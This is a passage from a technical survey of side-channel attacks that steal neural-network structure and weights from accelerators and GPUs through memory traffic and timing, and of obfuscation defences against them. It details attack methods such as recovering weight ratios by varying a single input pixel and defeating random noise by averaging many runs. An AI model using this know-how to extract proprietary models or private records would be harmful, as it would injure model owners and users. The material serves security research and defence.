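The attacker in these tests was also at a disadvantage, because its models had trained only on ordinary networks and the tool had searched for changes that would fool those same models. Li and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether an attacker could train a good copy from a decoy.

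### Learning to undo the changes

Ahmadi and colleagues designed their NeuroUnlock attack for the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Their attacker has a copy of NeurObfuscator and access to the victim's graphics processor, and can make as many decoys as training requires.

Ahmadi and colleagues generated 2,000 random networks and rewrote each one as a decoy. They ran the decoys, extracted a layer sequence from each trace with a DeepSniffer-style model, and paired it with the original network. They treated recovering the original as a translation problem in which each layer is a word, such as "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1" for a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels, 3×3 filters, stride 1 and padding 1. One recurrent network reads the decoy's sequence and another outputs the original, using an attention mechanism to find the relevant part of the decoy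 at each step. They trained this translator on 80% of the pairs.

The attack works because NeurObfuscator optimises every network by the same rules, leaving regular patterns that a translator can learn. The translator cut the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks it had not seen, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard classifiers (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32). The VGG-11 structure it recovered trained to an accuracy only 1.4% below the original's. The decoy's accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance for the ten categories in the test.

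These figures assume that the attacker has correctly recovered all the decoy's dimensions. Ahmadi and colleagues put the accuracy of that step at about 98%, though accuracy depends on the device.

The NeuroUnlock paper also proposes a defence, ReDLock, which removes the pattern by choosing changes at random. For each layer, it makes separate 50:50 choices about whether to use branching, skipping and deepening. ReDLock generates 20 versions of the network this way and keeps the one with the highest layer error rate. Against ReDLock, NeuroUnlock reduced the error rate on the standard classifiers only from 0.74 to 0.64. However, ReDLock doesn't take running time into account when it chooses, and it roughly doubled the latency, whereas NeurObfuscator increased it by 37% in the same tests.

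### Making the layers look alike

DeepSniffer can recognise layers because different types have different timing and memory profiles. A large convolution takes many cycles and reads a lot of data, while a fully connected layer at the end of a small network has a very different profile. In *DNN-Alias*, a later defence, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) try to give every layer a similar profile so that the attacker can't tell one type from another.

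DNN-Alias uses branching, skipping and deepening, again with a genetic algorithm, but it doesn't train an attacker to score the results. It measures the running time, memory reads and memory writes of each kernel, and calculates how much each of these varies across the network:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is the value for kernel i, x̄ is the average and N is the number of kernels. The search looks for a network that has low values of s and stays close to the latency budget. It can, for example, split a large convolution into pieces that take about as long as the smaller layers. Because the score doesn't involve any particular attack, the resulting network should be less specific to DeepSniffer than one produced by NeurObfuscator. But the layers remain far from identical. In the ResNet-20 example, the standard deviation of the running times fell by 32%, from about 80,300 cycles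 to 54,400.

The table compares the three defences. The error rates are averages over standard classifiers, and the last column covers adversarial examples against VGG-11.

| Defence | Layer error rate before NeuroUnlock | Layer error rate after NeuroUnlock | Average success of adversarial examples after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 51.7% |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | 40% |
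| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 | 51% |

DNN-Alias has by far the highest error rates, although its exact rate after NeuroUnlock is uncertain (the paper's introduction gives 1.1 instead of 0.9). Protection also varied between networks, with error rates before NeuroUnlock ranging from 0.3 to 3.5 among 700 random ones. Ahmadi and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the translator on decoys made by DNN-Alias. If they didn't, an attacker who did could probably do better.

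The last column shows that adversarial examples succeeded about as often against DNN-Alias as against NeurObfuscator, although DNN-Alias's layer error rate was almost three times as high. Without NeuroUnlock, examples based on either decoy succeeded less than 1% of the time. The layer error rate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do with a recovered structure.

The attacker may not have needed the trace to fool this victim, VGG-11. Examples that Ahmadi and colleagues made with a public ResNet-34 fooled it 88% of the time, more often than examples made with any of the recovered structures. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's structure wouldn't know which public family to choose, but this attacker can query the victim and could try several families to see which works best.

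### Decoys that are worth stealing

Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) point out in *ObfuNAS* that even if a defence works as intended and the attacker recovers only the decoy, the decoy may itself be a good design. A search that rewards differences from the original does nothing to prevent this, and adding layers and channels often makes a network more accurate.

Their most striking example comes from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of 423,000 network structures with their measured accuracies. They took a structure that classifies 77.2% of its test images correctly and looked for a decoy as different from it as possible. An attacker who trained that decoy from scratch would reach 93.02% accuracy. The example is extreme, since nobody would need to steal a network with 77.2% accuracy when the same collection lists much better ones for free. But the problem also appeared with networks whose accuracy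 is close to the best for the amount of arithmetic they need.

ObfuNAS therefore searches for the decoy with the lowest accuracy after training, within a limit on arithmetic. It assumes that the attacker extracts the decoy perfectly and trains networks as well as the owner does. Besides making layers wider, deeper or larger, ObfuNAS can replace simple operations with trainable ones. For instance, it can replace average pooling over a 3×3 window with a convolution that gives the same output, in which each channel's filter has nine weights of 1/9. The owner sets those weights by hand, but an attacker who starts from random weights has to learn them, which makes training harder. ObfuNAS can also add shortcuts between layers and multiply the data on them by zero. In the attacker's copy, the shortcuts carry real data and interfere with training.

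Zhou and colleagues also protected networks that use Swish, an activation function that, unlike ReLU, changes values again when applied a second time. So after a copying layer, they substitute a fake version that calculates x × t / t, where t is 1 + e⁻ˣ. This returns x unchanged, but the operations are so similar to those in Swish that an attacker who measures the timing should mistake one for the other.

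The table shows some results from the search with no limit on arithmetic. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues left out NeurObfuscator's fusion and schedule changes.

| Source of the original network | Original accuracy | NeurObfuscator decoy | ObfuNAS decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, smallest | 84.61% | 87.11% | 82.65% |
| NAS-Bench-101, middle | 89.63% | 91.73% | 87.02% |
| NAS-Bench-101, largest | 93.67% | 93.53% | 92.94% |
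| NAS-Bench-301, largest | 94.69% | 95.65% | 93.68% |
| AlphaNet, smallest | 77.78% | 77.96% | 77.41% |
| AlphaNet, largest | 80.82% | 81.23% | 80.85% |

NeurObfuscator's decoy was better than the original in five of these six cases, although it often needed more arithmetic. ObfuNAS usually lowered the attacker's accuracy by one to three percentage points, but had almost no effect on accuracy for AlphaNet, a family of efficient networks for the large ImageNet dataset. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaNet's bypasses make larger versions easy to train. They argue that even one percentage point matters when designers compete over small improvements. A thief who only wants a working product may not care about such a small loss, and could also try removing the added shortcuts.

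The VGG-11 decoy's failure in the NeuroUnlock tests doesn't contradict these results. Ahmadi and colleagues trained it for only 30 epochs, and whether a decoy trains well depends on the network and on which changes the tool makes. An owner who uses any of these tools should train the decoy before relying on it.

### Ordinary compilation as a disguise

A compiler already changes a network's memory accesses to make the network run faster. Hu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, might make their attack harder by optimising the order of operations and the data layout. Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues tested the idea in *Compilation as a Defense* (2023), using TVM's automatic tuner on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The tuner tries many versions of each operation and looks for the fastest.

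After 500 trials, DeepSniffer's score had dropped by 43% for the object detector YOLOv4, from 0.222 to 0.126, and by 40% for the image classifier DenseNet-121, from 0.168 to 0.101. A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual structures are identical. Unlike the other defences, tuning also speeds up the network. Tuning took 83 hours of processor time across all the tests.

The result is weaker than the percentages suggest because the attack did badly even before tuning, scoring no higher than 0.25 on any of the four test networks. DeepSniffer learns to recognize layers that use standard libraries, so the compiled code may simply have been too different from its training data. Trawicki and colleagues don't report what happens when the attacker trains on tuned networks.

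Li and colleagues give a reason to expect such an attacker to succeed. They tuned the same convolution three times, with 200, 400 and 800 trials, and got the same schedule each time. An attacker with the same compiler and the same type of device could therefore reproduce the tuned code and learn its traces. NeurObfuscator alters the schedule after tuning for this reason. In one example, it changed the tile factors for one dimension from 4, 8 and 4 to 1, 8 and 16. The product is 128 in both cases, so the layer does the same work in a different order. The alteration must be chosen carefully, because another one they tried greatly increased both memory reads and running time.

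Compilation can also create new clues for attackers. In *DeepCache*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that earlier cache attacks don't work on compiled networks, partly because these networks no longer use the shared libraries that the attacks monitored. But compilers arrange each operation to make good use of the cache, so different types of layer have distinct access patterns. An attack trained on those patterns recovered layer types and dimensions with more than 80% accuracy in many of the complex cases. The experiments used the caches of ordinary processors, so they don't measure what a bus would reveal, but they show that an attack that fails on compiled code may work once it is retrained or redesigned.

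### From graphics processors to the memory bus

None of this evidence comes from an accelerator's memory bus. Li and colleagues tested NeurObfuscator on two Nvidia graphics cards, a GTX 1660 and an RTX 3090, and left FPGAs and custom chips to future work. The NeuroUnlock, ReDLock and DNN-Alias experiments used an RTX 2080 Ti. Ahmadi and colleagues describe DNN-Alias as suitable for any hardware, but tested it only on that card. ObfuNAS counts arithmetic operations and doesn't measure traces.

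In the graphics processor experiments, the attacker read profiling counters, which report the time, memory traffic and cache use of each kernel. An attacker on the memory bus can't see cache counters but can see addresses. Li and colleagues also modelled an attacker closer to this one, who knows only times and the amount of DRAM traffic. For ResNet-18, however, they used only attackers with cache counters, because the others made too many mistakes on the unprotected network. The error rate of 2.44 is therefore weak evidence of how an attacker on the bus would perform.

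Changes that alter the arrays themselves should still work on an accelerator. One that runs a layer at a time would read and write a copied feature map like any other, and the attacker would see a genuine read-after-write link. But the overhead may be higher than on a graphics processor. A copying layer after VGG-16's first layer would move about 6.4 million bytes, nearly twice as many as the first layer. Preventing fusion would add a similar overhead if the accelerator normally applies ReLU before the output leaves the chip. Even the shortcuts in ObfuNAS, which add nothing to the arithmetic count, would make the accelerator read a feature map again.

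Schedule changes would probably work poorly on an accelerator, although they were NeurObfuscator's most effective way to disguise dimensions. New tile sizes change how often the accelerator transfers the same bytes, but not the address ranges that reveal array sizes. Changing the tile sizes might still hinder an observer who sees only bandwidth.

Branching adds layers with little overhead, but an attacker who can see memory addresses may be able to merge them again. If the tool split the filters of VGG-16's twelfth layer into two equal groups, the attacker would see two layers that read the same feature map, use 256 filters each and feed the same next layer. Some real networks have parallel layers, but SqueezeNet's, for example, use filters of different sizes. Two identical layers suggest a single layer with 512 filters. Shrivastava and Sarangi likewise conclude that splitting and fusing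 layers enlarges the search space only moderately, because the traffic volume and reuse pattern still reflect the original layers.

DNN-Alias may be the most vulnerable of these defences to an attacker who watches the memory bus. The layer error rate between its rewritten networks and the originals averages only 0.1, so most of its protection comes from making layers hard to classify. An attacker who can calculate each layer's dimensions from memory addresses doesn't need to classify layers by their profiles, and could recover a network very close to the original.

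## The case for compressing and packing feature maps

An attacker who calculates a layer's dimensions from memory addresses needs every array to take up a predictable amount of space, and compression makes that amount unpredictable. ReLU often leaves many zeros in a feature map, and an accelerator that stores only the nonzero values might write 40,000 bytes for one image and 55,000 for the next. Neither number equals H′ · W′ · K, so the equations of the 2018 attack no longer apply. Pruning, which removes a network's least useful weights after training, has the same effect on filters.

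Engineers adopted compression to save traffic and energy, so using it for protection seems to add no overhead. But it also makes the amount of traffic depend on the values being compressed. An attacker who counts the values that reach memory can learn things they could not learn from an uncompressed trace, including weights and facts about a user's input. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that compression can still protect a network if the accelerator packs the compressed data into blocks of equal size.

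### Weights from a count of non-zero values

The second stage of the 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh recovers weights from an accelerator that writes only non-zero values. The attacker needs to observe only the writes.

Take one filter with stride 1 and no padding, and an image that is zero everywhere except for a single value x in one corner. Only one position of the filter covers that corner, and there x meets a single weight w. With bias b, the output at that position is:

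max(0, w·x + b)

Every other output is max(0, b). The attacker changes x until the number of values in that output channel changes by one. At that point w·x + b = 0, so:

w / b = −1 / x

If w is 0.5 and b is −0.2, for example, an extra value appears once x passes 0.4, so w/b is −1/0.4, or −2.5. The attacker then moves to the next pixel, which the filter covers in two positions. One position uses the weight from the previous step, so the attacker can predict when that output will change and attribute any other change to the new weight. Repeating this across the pixels gives every weight in the filter as a multiple of the bias. If the attacker can also raise the threshold below which the accelerator discards values, a second crossing gives a second equation, which the attacker can use to find the bias.

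The equation also shows where the method fails. If the bias is zero, the crossing always comes at x = 0 and reveals only the sign of the weight. If the weight is very small, the crossing may need a larger x than the input format allows. Deeper layers are also harder to attack, because the attacker chooses only the image and earlier layers transform it.

### Filter sizes from the edge of the image

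In *HuffDuff* (2023), Yang, Nair and Lis attacked the structure of pruned networks on accelerators that skip zeros. The attacker again supplies images with a single non-zero value, but now moves that value from the edge of the image towards the middle.

In the middle of a feature map, every weight of the filter passes over the value at some point. Near the edge, some of those filter positions would lie outside the map, so the value contributes to fewer outputs. For a one-dimensional filter of width R = 2k + 1, with padding k, a value at position a from the edge contributes to:

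- a + k outputs if a is at most k
- 2k + 1 outputs from position k + 1 onwards, until the value nears the far edge

If the weights and the input value are positive and there is no bias, the attacker sees exactly this many non-zero outputs. Pruned weights lower the count, as in the third row of this table.

| Filter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
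| Width 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Width 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Width 5, second and fourth weights pruned | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Width 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The first and third filters each have three non-zero weights, so both reach a count of 3, but the first settles at position 2 and the third at position 3. If the count settles at position p, the filter's width is 2p − 1, even when pruning has removed some of the weights in between.

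A filter that has lost its outermost weights looks narrower than it is, and ReLU can hide a weight in the same way by setting negative outputs to zero. But a layer usually has dozens of filters, and they are unlikely to all lose the same outer weights.

The effect carries over to deeper layers because each layer spreads the value further. In a chain of 5×5 filters with stride 1 and no pooling, the counts would settle at positions 3, 5 and 7 in the first three layers, so an attacker could work out the filter sizes one after another. When Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced the attack on a scaled-down LeNet, the third layer's counts settled at position 7. The differences shrank with depth, which makes later layers harder to measure.

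The edge effect mainly reveals filter sizes, and HuffDuff also uses timing. According to *SparseLock*, the attack typically reduced the number of possible structures from roughly 10⁹⁸ for VGG-16 and 10⁹⁶ for ResNet-18 to between 40 and 70. An attacker could train all of the remaining candidates.

Earlier defences do little against this attack. The zeros that NeurObfuscator puts around filters don't change the number of non-zero outputs, and neither does encrypting the weights.

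### Answers and private records

Skipping zeros also weakens the argument for leaving the trace visible, because the accesses then vary with the image. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attacker who already has a copy of the trained network and wants to learn its output for someone else's image. The attacker runs their own images through the copy, records how many non-zero values each channel produces, and trains a small classifier to predict the network's output from those counts.

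The classifier guessed ResNet-20's answer correctly for 77.4% of images when there were ten categories and 64.1% when there were a hundred. For AlexNet, with ImageNet's thousand categories, it was right 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. When Wu and colleagues showed the attacker only how many groups of eight values contained a non-zero value, the three figures fell to 51.5%, 40.6% and 19.7%, still far above chance. They left open whether the attack works on real hardware.

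An attacker may not need the memory trace. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used timing to predict the classifications of embedded networks that exploit zeros. *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) used the response time of an online service to infer private records that the service never shows its users.

In their scenario, a customer sends a patient's identifier, and the service looks up the patient's private record and feeds it to a network. The record affects how many zeros arise inside the network, and hardware that skips zeros finishes sooner when there are more of them. The attacker collects response times for cases where the record is known, then trains a classifier on those times, the network's answers and the non-secret inputs.

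The classifier picked the right type of surgery from ten options 70.3% of the time on an Nvidia A100 and 61.1% on AMX, the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors. Accuracy ranged from 99% for caesarean sections to 24% for operations on blood vessels. Asher and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing, but the classifier had the answers and the other inputs as well as the timing, so timing may account for only part of the improvement.

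Running times mostly differed by 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, or 7 to 10 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. Asher and colleagues consider this large enough for a remote attack, though an attacker on a busy network would probably have to average many responses.

They estimate that turning off zero-skipping on AMX would double the running time and raise the energy per operation by up to 25%. They recommend holding every response until the longest possible running time has passed, which slowed the service by 7.24% on average. This hides the total time from a remote user, but someone watching the memory bus would still see how much data moved.

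### SparseLock's equal bins

HuffDuff needs an exact count of non-zero outputs, since the attacker has to tell two from three. SparseLock makes such small differences hard to see by moving data only in bins, which are equal-sized blocks of memory. In the simulations, each bin held 60 kilobytes.

1. It compresses each finished tile and encrypts the result.
2. It puts the tile in the current bin if there is room. It never splits a tile between bins.
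3. If the next tile doesn't fit, it fills the rest of the bin with encrypted zeros, writes the whole bin to memory and starts a new one.
4. It records each tile's bin and its position inside the bin in a protected table, which takes up 3.5 to 5 kilobytes on average.

To read a tile, the accelerator looks it up in the table and fetches the entire bin that holds it, so an observer sees only full bins, whatever they contain. The accelerator can hold three bins at a time. Like DNNCloak, it also keeps output feature maps in an on-chip buffer to disrupt the read-after-write links.

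The compression has two stages. For data with many zeros, the accelerator first stores the non-zero values in one list and their rows and columns in two others. It then compresses the three lists in parallel. One method stores a base value and the differences from it, so 100, 103, 101 and 106 become 100 followed by 0, 3, 1 and 6, which need fewer bits. Data with few zeros skips the first stage, because the lists of positions would take more space than the zeros they replace.

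In simulations of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, compression alone made the accelerator 2.5 times as fast as the baseline, and SparseLock made it 1.7 times as fast. Packing and padding therefore reduced the compressed accelerator's speed by about a third. Shrivastava and Sarangi give SparseLock's advantage over DNNCloak as 47.13% in one place and 47.31% in another, and elsewhere describe DNNCloak as 1.7 times slower.

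They tried HuffDuff against SparseLock, and the attack failed. This is plausible because a few extra values rarely change the number of bins. They estimate that SparseLock restores the search space to 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ structures for VGG-16 and 5.1 × 10⁹⁶ for ResNet-18.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It relies on the difficulty of working out what each bin contains, which they relate to inverse bin packing, a problem with no known fast solution for all large cases. But an attacker who wants the size of a feature map doesn't need to know what is in each bin. The number of bins gives an upper limit on the compressed size, and large feature maps still tend to fill more bins than small ones. In the tests, the correlation between the observed traffic and the quantity SparseLock is meant to hide was 0.566, compared with 0.923 for DNNCloak and 0.211 for random data.

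SparseLock also packs tiles without randomness, which Shrivastava and Sarangi consider unnecessary in practice. The same input therefore always fills the same number of bins. An attacker might look for an image that almost fills the last bin, then make small changes and watch for another bin to appear. The number of bins would then reveal small differences again, at least in the early layers, where the attacker has most control over the values.

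### Why NeuroPlug multiplies as well as adds

NeuroPlug keeps the equal bins but adds noise and changes how the accelerator stores and orders the data. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe what the attacker sees with this equation:

Y = CX + N

X is the true size of the data, Y is the traffic volume the attacker observes and N is the noise. C is the compressed size divided by the original size, so it lies between 0 and 1. (NeuroPlug's first definition of X and Y counts tiles, but its later analysis treats Y as traffic volume.)

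Most earlier defences only add traffic or remove some of it, so the attacker observes Y = X + N, where X is the original traffic and N is the change. An attacker who learns N can subtract it to get X. Compression also scales X by an unknown C, so the same attacker gets only CX. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that published networks compress by factors between 1.5 and 40, so if 200,000 bytes remain after subtracting N, the original size could be anywhere from 300,000 to 8 million bytes. They calculate that this uncertainty greatly enlarges the search space, even for an attacker who has removed N.

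The hardware designer can't leak C, because C depends on the network and the input. But an attacker who supplies the image can compress it and estimate C for the first layer or two. NeuroPlug therefore adds dummy data to the first layer's tiles before compressing them, and the model's owner can do the same in other layers to change C further.

The noise has two parts, N = α + N′, where α is constant for a given model and N′ is random and never negative. N′ follows a bell curve whose width is also random, so the amount of variation has no stable pattern. NeuroPlug stores α, the settings for N′ and the dummy data in the encrypted model file, which serves as part of the key. If the designer wired α and these settings into the chip instead, an attacker who knew the design could subtract α. Keeping them in the file also lets each model have its own values, and if they leak, the owner can send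 out the model again with new ones.

### Three tiles in equal bins

A feature map has three dimensions, so its tiles have no natural order. NeuroPlug arranges them along a one-dimensional path, which Shrivastava and Sarangi call a space-filling curve. The path goes through all the channels of the first tile, then through the other tiles in that row, and then continues with the next row. NeuroPlug orders filters similarly, placing all the weights for the first output channel before those for the second. This turns every array into one long stream that the accelerator can compress and cut into bins.

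The accelerator writes its output in the same order, ready for the next layer, and reads or writes each feature map only once where possible. This removes the clue an attacker could get by counting how often a layer reads the same data. Unlike SparseLock, NeuroPlug can split a tile between two bins. Each bin begins with a small table listing the starting address of every tile in it.

Suppose a layer has three 80-kilobyte tiles, A, B and C. They compress to 35, 40 and 30 kilobytes, and the bins hold 60 kilobytes each. If we leave out the tables, the two designs would pack the tiles like this.

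| Design | First bin | Second bin | Third bin | Traffic volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseLock | A (35), padding (25) | B (40), padding (20) | C (30), padding (30) | 180 kilobytes |
| NeuroPlug | A (35), half of B (20), empty (5) | rest of B (20), all of C (30), empty (10) | none | 120 kilobytes |

SparseLock needs three bins because no two tiles fit together. NeuroPlug needs two, even though it leaves at least 5 kilobytes of each bin empty as noise. The original size was 240 kilobytes and the compressed size is 105, so the compression ratio is 0.4375 and the equation becomes:

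120 = 0.4375 × 240 + 15

A 480-kilobyte layer that compressed twice as well would also leave 105 kilobytes to pack, so the attacker would see two bins in either case.

Timing could still reveal a bin's contents, since a bin with more tiles takes longer to process. NeuroPlug sets a maximum number of tiles per bin and makes every bin take as long as a full one. If the maximum is two, each bin in the example takes the time of two tiles, so the three tiles in two bins take the time of four. The total time depends only on the number of bins, which the attacker can already count.

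### When the data doesn't fit on the chip

Reading everything once is easy if a layer's input and filters both fit in the on-chip buffer. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated an accelerator with a 182-kilobyte main buffer, which is too small for most layers of VGG-16, and they treat three cases separately. The VGG-16 layers below are examples, with sizes given before compression.

In the first case, the input fits on the chip but the filters don't, as in the twelfth layer. The accelerator keeps the input there and divides the filters into groups, each of which produces some of the output channels. It reads one group at a time and finishes that group's channels before reading the next. Every filter still crosses the bus once, in the same order as if they had all fit. The gaps between reads could reveal where a group ends, so NeuroPlug keeps the time between bins constant here too.

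The second case is the reverse, as in the second layer. The accelerator keeps the filters and reads the input a few bins at a time, writing the finished output as it goes. An observer sees one pass through the input and one through the output, just as they would with a larger buffer.

The third case causes a leak. The fifth layer has an input of 401,408 bytes and 294,912 bytes of filters, and neither fits in the buffer. If the accelerator divides the input into three parts, it has to read all the filters once for each part. An observer who sees the same filter addresses three times learns roughly how large the input is compared with the buffer.

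NeuroPlug stores several copies of the filters one after another, so that each pass uses new addresses. For the fifth layer, three copies would take up 884,736 bytes, and the attacker would see a single pass through what looks like a larger set of filters. The copies add no traffic, because the filters had to cross the bus three times anyway, but they triple the memory needed for the filters. The copies also look different from one another, as long as the encryption depends on the address.

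A layer that needs many passes would require too many copies, so the owner can store fewer and repeat the sequence. With twelve passes and four copies, the attacker sees one long sequence three times. They learn that the real number of passes is a multiple of three, but not the number of copies, which is kept secret as part of the model.

Sometimes even a single tile with all its channels is too large for the chip. The accelerator then writes several shorter streams and alternates between them when it reads the data for the next layer. NeuroPlug also chooses the number of parts at random, in the same way as it chooses the noise, so the divisions don't always reflect the size of the buffer.

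### Pixels that neighbouring tiles share

Reading each tile once is difficult when a filter needs pixels from a neighbouring tile. NeuroPlug starts in the top left corner and works from left to right, so each tile needs pixels only from the neighbours to its left and above it. The accelerator has just processed the tile on the left and can keep that tile's edge in a small buffer.

The tile above belongs to the previous row of tiles, and the accelerator may have processed many others since. It has to save the bottom edge of that whole row until it processes the next one. In VGG-16's second layer, this would be two rows of 224 pixels with 64 channels, or 28,672 bytes. If there isn't enough room, the accelerator writes the shared pixels to memory as a separate stream and reads them back in the same order. This avoids fetching whole tiles twice, but it adds some traffic and another stream for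 the attacker to observe.

Pooling also disturbs the arrangement, because 2×2 pooling reduces each tile to a quarter of its size. Several such layers could shrink the tiles to single pixels. NeuroPlug then reads a large part of the feature map into the buffer and forms new tiles.

### What the bins still show

NeuroPlug cannot disguise the extra read that a bypass requires. Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge that an attacker will learn that the bypass exists, but they expect the attacker to have trouble finding its source because NeuroPlug blurs the boundaries between layers.

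That protection may be weak, since the attacker can still read the addresses. They show which bins the accelerator reads a second time and when it wrote them. Even without exact layer boundaries, this shows roughly where in the network the bypass begins. The first read of a newly written bin is also an ordinary read-after-write link, so the boundaries may be easier to find than Shrivastava and Sarangi suggest. Their search-space calculation doesn't depend on hiding the boundaries, because it assumes that the attacker already knows them. ResNets, with a bypass every few layers, would still reveal much of their connection pattern.

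NeuroPlug may also leak information about the input. Shrivastava and Sarangi designed it to hide the network's structure, and their security tests measure how much the trace reveals about filter sizes, traffic volumes and the distance between writes and reads. But C changes with the image. An image that produces more zeros can fill fewer bins, and because every bin takes the same time, the network can finish sooner. Bins of 60 kilobytes make the counts far coarser than the groups of eight values that Wu and colleagues tried, but the tests don't show whether an attacker could still guess the network's answer from the number of bins in each layer.

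To hide the input as well, the accelerator would have to add dummy bins until every image produced the same number of bins in any given layer. Each layer would need enough bins for the image that compresses worst, so the padding would cancel much of the traffic reduction from compression.

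## Whether protection survives repeated measurement

NeuroPlug, DNNCloak and the 2019 shuffling defence all make random changes to the memory trace. The changes can differ in every run, but the network stays the same, and under the usual threat model the attacker can run it any number of times. Random changes therefore protect the network only if they still hide it after thousands of traces. Oblivious RAM and a common padded schedule avoid this problem by making the traces of different models look the same.

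### What repetition removes

Suppose a layer moves X bytes and the accelerator adds N dummy bytes, choosing a new N from 0 to 8,000 in each run, with every value equally likely. The attacker sees X + N. The average of N is 4,000 and its standard deviation, σ, is 8,000/√12, or about 2,309 bytes. If the attacker averages n runs and subtracts 4,000, the typical error is:

error = σ / √n

The smallest of the n measurements is even more useful, because dummy accesses only add traffic and the run with the least noise is therefore closest to X. The expected minimum of n draws between 0 and 8,000 is 8,000/(n + 1).

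| Runs | Typical error of the average (bytes) | Expected noise in the smallest measurement (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,309 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 231 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 0.8 |

The minimum works this well only if small values of N are common. If N followed a bell curve, its lowest values would be rare and the attacker would need more runs.

The same method works against a defence that removes traffic. DNNCloak keeps a random fraction of each output in a buffer of up to 32 kilobytes, so the attacker looks for the largest measurement instead. If the accelerator picks a new fraction uniformly at random in each run, the largest of 1,000 measurements should be within about 33 bytes of the true size. The 2019 defence shuffles memory at a random moment in the 512 cycles before a layer starts. If the timing is otherwise steady, the latest of 1,000 shuffles should begin within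 about half a cycle of the layer's start.

Averaging repeated measurements does not remove fixed padding. If the accelerator always adds α bytes to X bytes of real traffic, every run gives X + α. But an attacker who knows α can subtract it. The attacker may also be able to calculate α, because they supply the image and so know the size of the first layer's input. If that input is not compressed, subtracting its size from the observed traffic gives α. If the designer used the same padding for every layer, the attacker then knows the padding for the other layers too.

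Rounding traffic up to whole bins also resists averaging, but random noise can undo some of the benefit. Suppose the data and fixed padding total 117,000 bytes, and each bin holds 60,000. Without random noise, the attacker always sees two bins. If the accelerator adds between 0 and 8,000 random bytes, a third bin appears whenever the noise exceeds 3,000, which happens in 62.5% of runs. An attacker who knows the noise distribution can estimate the total from that percentage, with a typical error of about 120 bytes after 1,000 runs. NeuroPlug makes this harder by keeping the noise settings secret. The attack also fails if the total is too far below a bin's upper limit for the noise to cross it.

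### Three attacks on earlier defences

In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi combine three attacks.

The statistical attack collects traces from many runs, inputs and devices and takes their average or minimum. Averaging over several devices also defeats noise that depends on each chip's manufacturing variations.

The Kerckhoff attack subtracts any constant offset that remains after averaging repeated measurements. In the paper's example, a defence adds noise averaging 22,400 bytes to VGG-16's first layer. Averaging enough runs gives the true size plus 22,400 bytes, and an insider who knows the design can provide the offset to subtract. As evidence that insiders are a realistic threat, the paper cites a report that ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, accused an employee of selling its secrets.

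The side-information attack uses knowledge of similar networks. Feature maps are usually square, so their sizes have the form M² × N. For example, 150,528 is 224² × 3. The attacker can discard any size that isn't divisible by a square larger than 1. Only about 39% of whole numbers pass this test, so for 13 layers it reduces the number of combinations by a factor of roughly 200,000. The attacker can rule out many more using the typical proportions of published networks.

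Side information is less useful when the victim model has an unusual design. In December 2024, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at NC State reported the first successful model extraction from Google's Edge TPU. They note that earlier side-channel attacks failed on previously unknown models.

Shrivastava and Sarangi say that their three attacks broke all six earlier defences they considered, in at most 60,000 runs. They worked with simulations, and estimate that that many runs would take 8 to 10 hours on a real 7-nanometre accelerator, or about half a second per run.

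The claim is broader than the evidence for it, which includes example attacks but no list of the structure recovered from each defence. Two of the six defences, NPUFort and the scheme by Zuo and colleagues, mainly encrypt selected weights, so it is unsurprising that their access patterns remain visible. The example with 22,400 bytes is meant to represent NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, but those tools choose their changes separately for each network and wire no constant into the chip, so an insider at the chip maker would have no constant to leak. NeuroUnlock is better evidence against NeurObfuscator because it learned from examples to reverse the tool's choices.

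### Measuring what remains hidden

Zewe (2023) explains in *MIT researchers devise a way to evaluate cybersecurity methods* that engineers often accept some leakage because blocking a side channel completely would take too many resources for many systems. They then need to measure how much information still gets out. *Metior* (Deutsch, Na and colleagues, 2023) offers a general model for these partial defences, including those that shape memory traffic. Papers on accelerators use at least six measures, and a defence can do well on one and badly on another.

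The simplest is the number of candidates left, such as the 24 structures for AlexNet in the 2018 attack. It treats every candidate as equally likely. The rank of the true value corrects for this. The attacker sorts the candidates from most to least probable, and the rank is the position of the right one. *Microwalk-CI* (2022), which describes a tool for finding leaks in JavaScript programs, uses the average rank, called guessing entropy:

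G = Σ i · Pr[candidate i is correct]

With four equally likely candidates, G is 2.5. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, G falls to 1.6, although there are still four candidates.

Mutual information measures how much a trace Y tells the attacker about a secret X:

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr[x, y] · log₂( Pr[x, y] / (Pr[x] · Pr[y]) )

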